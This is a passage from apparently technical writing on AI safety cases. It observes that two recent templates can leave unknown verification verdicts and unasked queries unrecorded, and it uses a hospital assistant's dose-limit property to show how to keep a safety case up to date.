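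A more recent framework, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), provides templates that accept test results, certificates, proofs and monitoring summaries as evidence. It doesn't model the verification process that produces them. A developer could therefore enter a proof about a small filter without recording that 40 queries stayed unknown or that nobody posed a query about the main model. The AMLAS template in section 7 allows similar omissions. A developer who uses these templates can prevent them by adding both the unknown verdicts and the missing queries as defeaters.

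*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that frontier AI can learn from older safety-critical industries, where engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. For the hospital's assistant, this would mean revisiting the list of claims without queries whenever the model, its tools or its users change. Sometimes the team will turn part of a vague claim into a precise property, such as "the assistant never recommends more than the maximum dose on the label". The first attempt to verify that property may well add an unknown verdict to the report, even though the team now knows more precisely what it has left to prove.
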